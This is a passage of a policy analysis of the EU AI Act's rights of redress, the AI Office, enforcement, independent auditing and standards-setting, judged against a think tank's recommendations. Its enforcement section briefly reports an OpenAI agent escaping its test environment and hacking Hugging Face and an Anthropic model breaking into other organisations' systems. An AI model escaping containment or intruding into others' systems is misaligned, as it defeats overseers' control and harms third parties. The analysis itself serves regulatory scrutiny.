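Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The Parliament's version was narrower. As the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises it, that version let a person complain about a system "relating to him or her". Under the final Act, an organisation that tests hiring tools can complain without finding a rejected applicant. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. The Parliament would have required it to tell the complainant about progress and the outcome.

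**Article 86** lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Parliament's version also covered harm to socio-economic well-being and included the input data behind the decision in the explanation. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR already gives people information about the logic of decisions made solely by machines, so Article 86 is most useful where a person made the final decision with a machine's help.

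Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act, such as a recruiter who discovers that the company's software marks down older applicants. The directive covers people who learn of infringements through their work, and does not directly help the applicants.

Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that consumer organisations and other approved bodies can enforce in court on behalf of a group of consumers. This spares individuals the cost of suing alone, but only when they are affected as consumers.

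The negotiators removed the right to take the authority to court. Under the Parliament's Article 68b, a person could have challenged an authority's binding decision about them, and could also have sued if the authority failed to handle their complaint or didn't update them on it within three months. Article 85 leaves other remedies untouched, so people may still be able to sue under national law, but their options when an authority doesn't respond will vary from country to country. The institute had asked for rights to complain, to receive an explanation and to seek a judicial remedy. It got the first two in weaker form, so the verdict is *adopted in part*.

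The institute had also expected these rights to work alongside a "forthcoming AI Liability Directive", which the Commission had proposed in September 2022 to help people claim compensation. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, do cover software. They compensate for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost job opportunity.

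### Two rejected applicants

Suppose a private manufacturer uses software to rank 400 job applicants, interviews the top 20, and rejects a woman ranked 180th. Suppose also that the software came onto the market after the high-risk rules began to apply.

The software evaluates individuals for recruitment, so it falls under Annex III. Its provider cannot use the filter because the software profiles people. Under Article 26(11), the manufacturer must tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system on her. Article 26(7), which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives, does not cover her because she does not work there. The manufacturer has not done a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and did not have to, since it is a private company that provides no public service. It probably did need a data protection impact assessment, but it does not normally have to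 show it to her.

She can then ask for an explanation under Article 86. If the manufacturer replies that the ranking determined who got an interview, and that a five-year gap in her employment counted heavily against her, she may have the beginnings of a claim for indirect discrimination, because women are more likely to have taken time out to raise children. She can also send these facts to the market surveillance authority in a complaint under Article 85. The authority may investigate the software, but it cannot give her the job or award her damages. For those she would have to go to court under ordinary discrimination law. The Liability Directive would have helped her there, because a single explanation does not show how the system treated the other 399 applicants. The court might still order the manufacturer to disclose that evidence, depending on national procedure.

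Now suppose a bank's AI system gives a man a low credit score and the bank refuses him a loan. He has the same rights to notice and complaint as the job applicant, and for many kinds of loan EU consumer credit law also gives him a right to an explanation and to human review. Before first using the system, the bank must have completed a FRIA that identified which groups the system might harm, planned for that harm and described a complaints mechanism. He has no right to see the assessment, but the authority has the results and, if he complains, can compare what happened to him with what the bank predicted. Because he is a consumer, an organisation could also bring a collective action for him and others in his position, which is much less likely for the job applicant.

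This difference is hard to justify in principle. Losing a job can do as much damage as losing a loan, and Annex III treats both uses as high-risk. The narrower duty spares many private employers, including small ones, from writing assessments. But Article 29a had already exempted smaller firms from the consultation, which was probably its most burdensome part, and the negotiators could have exempted them from more without also exempting large employers.

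### Too weak or too heavy

Businesses objected that the high-risk rules were too demanding. In an open letter of July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union accepted part of this complaint in the preamble to the Omnibus, which describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected", partly because standards were late.

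Civil society groups drew the opposite conclusion. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights organisations, argues that the amending law "should never have been put forward", that it weakens the Act, and that it encourages further lobbying against rights that campaigners had already won. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* objects above all to the delay, and to changing a law without a proper impact assessment or public consultation. ECNL contributed to EDRi's analysis, so the two assessments are not independent.

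Late standards are a good reason to delay some of the rules, because a provider that has to prove its training data is sufficiently representative needs to know how an authority will judge that. But the Omnibus also moved deployers' notice duty and the FRIA to December 2027, along with everything else in the same part of the Act. Late standards are a poor reason to delay deployers' duties, since an employer does not need a European technical standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them.

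It did not change the start date of Articles 85 to 87, which have applied since 2 August 2026. People can already complain about breaches of rules in force, such as the bans. The right to an explanation, however, covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply for another year. An employer could argue that the right covers no decisions until then.

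ECNL also warns that providers will rush non-compliant systems onto the market before the deadline. The exemption for older systems gives them a reason to. It affects deployers' duties too, because it covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. If the manufacturer in the example bought a ranking tool that was already on sale in November 2027, and nobody significantly changed its design, the rejected applicant might have no right under the Act to be told about the software or to have its role explained.

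## Supervision, outside inspection and public participation

The applicant rejected by the ranking software can complain to an authority, but her complaint will achieve little if the authority lacks staff, expertise or the power to investigate. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that national authorities would be ready. It quoted a Brookings article which found that, of the EU's five most populous countries, only Spain seemed well prepared. It also noted that protection under the GDPR had at times varied between countries. It recommended a strong central regulator, backed by outside inspectors and public participation in making the rules.

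### An AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office that Parliament proposed would have been an independent EU body with its own legal personality. It would mostly have advised, monitored and coordinated, while national authorities enforced the law. The final Act made the AI Office part of the European Commission, which leaves it somewhat less independent, but also gave it much more power. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, and it must entrust that work to the AI Office.

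Under Articles 91 to 93, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Commission first asks the provider for documents and information. If these do not settle whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can test the model through an API or with access to the source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can then ask the provider to meet its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

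The recommendation to create a central AI Office is *adopted*. The institute agreed only "broadly" with the Parliament's design. The office that was created has direct powers over model developers, which makes it closer to the regulator the institute described than a coordinating body would have been.

### Money and staff

That verdict is based on the briefing's summary, where the institute asks only for the office. In the longer version, the institute also asks for funding on the scale of other safety regulators and a right to charge large developers a compulsory fee, neither of which the Act provides.

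The institute put Britain's Civil Aviation Authority at £140 million and over 1,000 staff and its Office for Nuclear Regulation at around £90 million and 700 staff, citing no source for either. It argued that an EU agency should have considerably more money and staff because the EU market is so much larger. The figures work out at roughly £130,000 to £140,000 per member of staff, which gives an idea of what technical regulators cost, but they are less useful for deciding how many people the AI Office needs. An aviation regulator licenses pilots and inspects airlines, whereas the AI Act leaves most of the comparable work to national authorities.

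The European Medicines Agency, which the institute says gets 80% of its funding from the companies it regulates, is a better argument for a fee. But companies pay the agency largely to assess and monitor particular medicines. The AI Act has no approval step for models, so the AI Office would have had to charge for supervision in general. The EU already charges the largest online platforms an annual supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act (DSA), so a levy on AI developers would have been workable too.

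The European Union's Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), introduced some narrower charges. The AI Office can now reclaim the cost of dealing with non-compliance for the AI systems it supervises, and providers of those systems pay for any third-party assessment. Fines on these systems go into the general EU budget. The AI Office must also receive "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on ordinary budget negotiations.

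The office has grown. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the Act. He wanted more than 200. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* later put the total at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire 53, which may include those 38.

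If 5 to 15 companies have systemic-risk duties, as the drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed, a unit of 40 has about three to eight people per company. That is probably enough to read the documents and ask good questions, but not to repeat much of the testing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". It cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

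### Who supervises which systems

The AI Office and national authorities share supervision of AI systems, as opposed to models. Article 70 requires every member state to have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products on the market, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that carry out third-party assessments. The Omnibus increased the AI Office's share of supervision from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

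| Product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| Systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a model developer's chatbot | AI Office, except in areas such as regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts |
| Systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Most other systems, such as a start-up's hiring tool built on another company's model | National authorities |
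| Systems used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

A national authority investigating the start-up's hiring tool may need information that only the model's developer has. If the authority cannot get that information, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant.

The institute wanted the AI Office to coordinate cases that crossed borders or involved suspected widespread infringements, including through on-site and remote inspections. Under Article 74, national authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in at least two member states. The AI Office helps coordinate these investigations, and national authorities can inspect premises under general product-safety law. But Articles 88 to 94 give the AI Office no power to enter a model developer's premises, so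 the recommendation is *adopted in part*.

The Omnibus has since given the AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can call on the police if a company resists, and must get a judge's authorisation where national law requires it. A company that keeps refusing faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of refusal. The AI Office can search a developer's premises over its chatbot, but for the underlying model it relies mainly on requests for documents and access. Fortune reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview companies' staff.

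### Monitoring, advice and guidance

The institute wanted the AI Office to monitor the field, forecast developments, and publish serious incidents and near misses. This was *adopted in part*. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner if somebody has died or the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure, and the authorities must tell the Commission. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under Article 68, can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose risks across the EU. But the Act does not require the AI Office to forecast developments or publish incidents, and providers do not have to report near misses, because an incident counts as serious only if it has led to harm.

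The institute's evidence for sharing incidents is weak because it comes from a survey of expert opinion, which can show support for the idea but not whether it reduces harm. The institute wrote that 96% of 51 experts supported such mechanisms, citing its own report *Regulating AI in the UK*. The sample matches a spring 2023 survey in which Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked people from AI companies, universities and civil society what leading AI developers should do.

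The institute also credited aviation's shared monitoring of incidents with helping to cut fatality risk by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while passenger kilometres grew by 5% a year. That growth amounts to about 63% over ten years, so if the risk is per kilometre, expected deaths fell to about 28% of their 1998 level (0.17 × 1.63). But aircraft, training and regulations also changed in that decade, and American pilots had been reporting near misses confidentially since the 1970s, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing incidents. There is still a good case for reporting near misses, since they are much more common than disasters and regulators can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

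The institute's third request, *adopted in part*, was for permanent sub-groups of AI developers and others in the AI Office's advisory forum, to discuss foundation models and research. Article 67 creates a forum with members from industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia, and requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The Commission appoints these members for two-year terms. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the three European standards bodies have permanent seats. The forum may set up standing sub-groups but doesn't have to, and it issues opinions only when the Commission or the AI Board, which represents the member states, asks for them.

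"An EU AI Act that works for people and society" also recommends powers to issue "(binding)" guidance and to work on standards, benchmarks and codes of conduct. The Act gives the Commission and the AI Office a role in all of these, but the guidelines under Article 96 do not bind companies or courts. The Commission was also supposed to adopt a compulsory template by February 2026 for how providers monitor high-risk systems after sale, but the Omnibus replaced this with a requirement to issue guidance by September 2027.

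### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received them, but gave the date as 1 September. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

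After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into the systems of three other organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the Euronews report, says that each company had volunteered some documents but the AI Office did not think these were enough. Henna Virkkunen,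 the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, without naming the companies.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to address risks from a model's development, sale and use. The exemption looks weak for a model that was already on sale when the incident happened, though the companies have a better argument if the model was unreleased. The outcome matters beyond these two cases, because a regulator that cannot act on accidents during testing would often have to wait until the dangerous model was on the market. No reports of a fine on a model provider had appeared by early December.

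### One regulator or many

Scarce expertise is a good reason for central supervision. Few people can test an advanced model. Under national supervision, 27 authorities would have to compete for them, and developers would have to answer 27 sets of questions about the same product. Many of the authorities were also designated late. Member states had until August 2025 to name them and publish their contact details, but the Omnibus still referred to delays in July 2026.

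National authorities are better placed to judge how people use AI. A Portuguese labour inspector knows Portuguese employment law and can read a rejected applicant's letter, and the financial supervisors who already oversee banks understand lending. National authorities' independence also has a firmer guarantee. Article 70 requires them to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but Article 64 has no such rule for the Commission's AI Office. The Commission also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Either role could make it reluctant to pursue a case.

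The AI Office's exclusive powers add to this risk. If a national authority suspects a breach involving a chatbot that only the office supervises, it can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months. If the office declines, it must give reasons, but the national authority can't take over the case.

The Act's division of supervision is sensible overall, because knowledge of a model is useful in every country, while knowledge of a workplace or a court is mostly local. Its weakness is that the AI Office is part of the Commission, which a separate agency could have avoided. The Commission will therefore be assessing part of itself when it evaluates the office's powers and resources, which it must do by August 2028, and when it reports a year later on whether the EU needs an agency.

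### Outside researchers and auditors

The institute did not want to rely on even a good regulator alone, or on a single check before sale. It cited Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them. University researchers in the United States helped to expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The institute wanted vetted researchers to be able to test AI models in a similar way, with legal protection if they acted in good faith.

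The Ada Lovelace Institute took the idea of vetted access from the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a regulator for data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. The AI Act gives researchers no such right. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but they work for the regulator and must respect companies' confidentiality. The DSA could help researchers study AI that is part of a very large platform, but it gives them data about the platform rather than a model to test.

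The Act does not protect outside auditors either. Its whistleblower rules cover people who learn of a breach through their work. If a university researcher got a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous toxin and published a warning without the instructions, the developer could close her account for breaking its terms of use, or threaten to sue, and the Act would not stop it. Both recommendations are *not adopted*.

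The voluntary Code of Practice does more for independent evaluators. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree, with some exceptions, to give enough of them free access to their systemic-risk models after release. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators for testing models or publishing findings, if the evaluators meet conditions such as respecting users' confidential data and following a procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. This is close to what the institute asked for, but the company sets the criteria and chooses the evaluators, whereas under the Digital Services Act a regulator vets researchers. Meta has not signed the Code, so these commitments do not bind it.

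Developers reasonably worry that wider access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model. In response, the institute proposed structured access, which lets researchers test a model without receiving a copy. This addresses much of the problem, and vetting by a regulator would reduce it further.

### Benchmarks

Inspectors also need standards to measure AI systems against. The institute pointed out that private benchmarks and competitions drove much of the recent progress in AI, which means the industry largely decides what counts as progress. It proposed an EU Benchmarking Institute, partly funded by large developers, to work with national measurement authorities on safety tests and thresholds.

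The request is *adopted in part*, because the Act creates no such institute but gives some of its proposed work to other bodies. Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage benchmarks for the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems. The scientific panel helps to develop ways of evaluating models, and Article 84 requires the Commission to designate testing centres that can advise authorities. A single institute would have been more clearly responsible for keeping tests up to date, which matters because developers can train their models to do well on any test that stays the same for long.

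### Who writes the standards

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and their expert committees draft it. National standards bodies then vote on the draft. If the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

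Some of the details in standards are political. A standard on bias, for example, might have to specify how much more often a hiring tool may wrongly reject women than men. The institute argued that standards bodies had neither the expertise nor the legitimacy to decide such questions, and backed the Parliament's proposals for wider participation and more openness. Companies can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings, but few charities or trade unions can.

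Under Article 40, the Commission must consult the advisory forum before it requests a standard, and those who write standards should ensure balanced representation. Article 62 requires member states to help smaller firms and other interested groups take part in standard-setting. The recommendation is *adopted in part*, because these provisions don't guarantee civil society groups money or a vote, and the Act does little to open up the drafting.

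The delays have made participation harder. Only one of the standards had been published by October 2026, so the pressure to finish the rest is strong. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups of experts complete the delayed drafts, and to skip the final vote on a standard if an earlier vote had been positive. These changes may save companies months of waiting to learn what compliance involves, but they give outsiders fewer chances to object.

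### A citizens' panel

The institute's last proposal was to make a panel of representative users, or a citizens' assembly, a permanent part of the advisory forum. The AI Office would consult it on changes to the high-risk list, the release of large models and secondary legislation. The institute had run a similar exercise in Britain, the Citizens' Biometrics Council, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part in "alignment assemblies", which use public opinion to inform decisions about releasing models. It wanted public institutions to oversee such exercises instead of leaving them to companies.

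The Act has no such panel, so the recommendation is *not adopted*. The Commission chooses the forum's members from "stakeholders with recognised expertise", which rules out most of the people normally chosen by lot for an assembly. Civil society organisations can speak for some of them, but those that campaign on AI may not share the views of people who have never thought much about it.

A panel would have had little role in model releases, because the Act does not require public approval beforehand. It would have been more useful on the high-risk list. Deciding whether companion chatbots for teenagers belong on it requires technical evidence about harm, but also a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, which engineers have no special authority to make.
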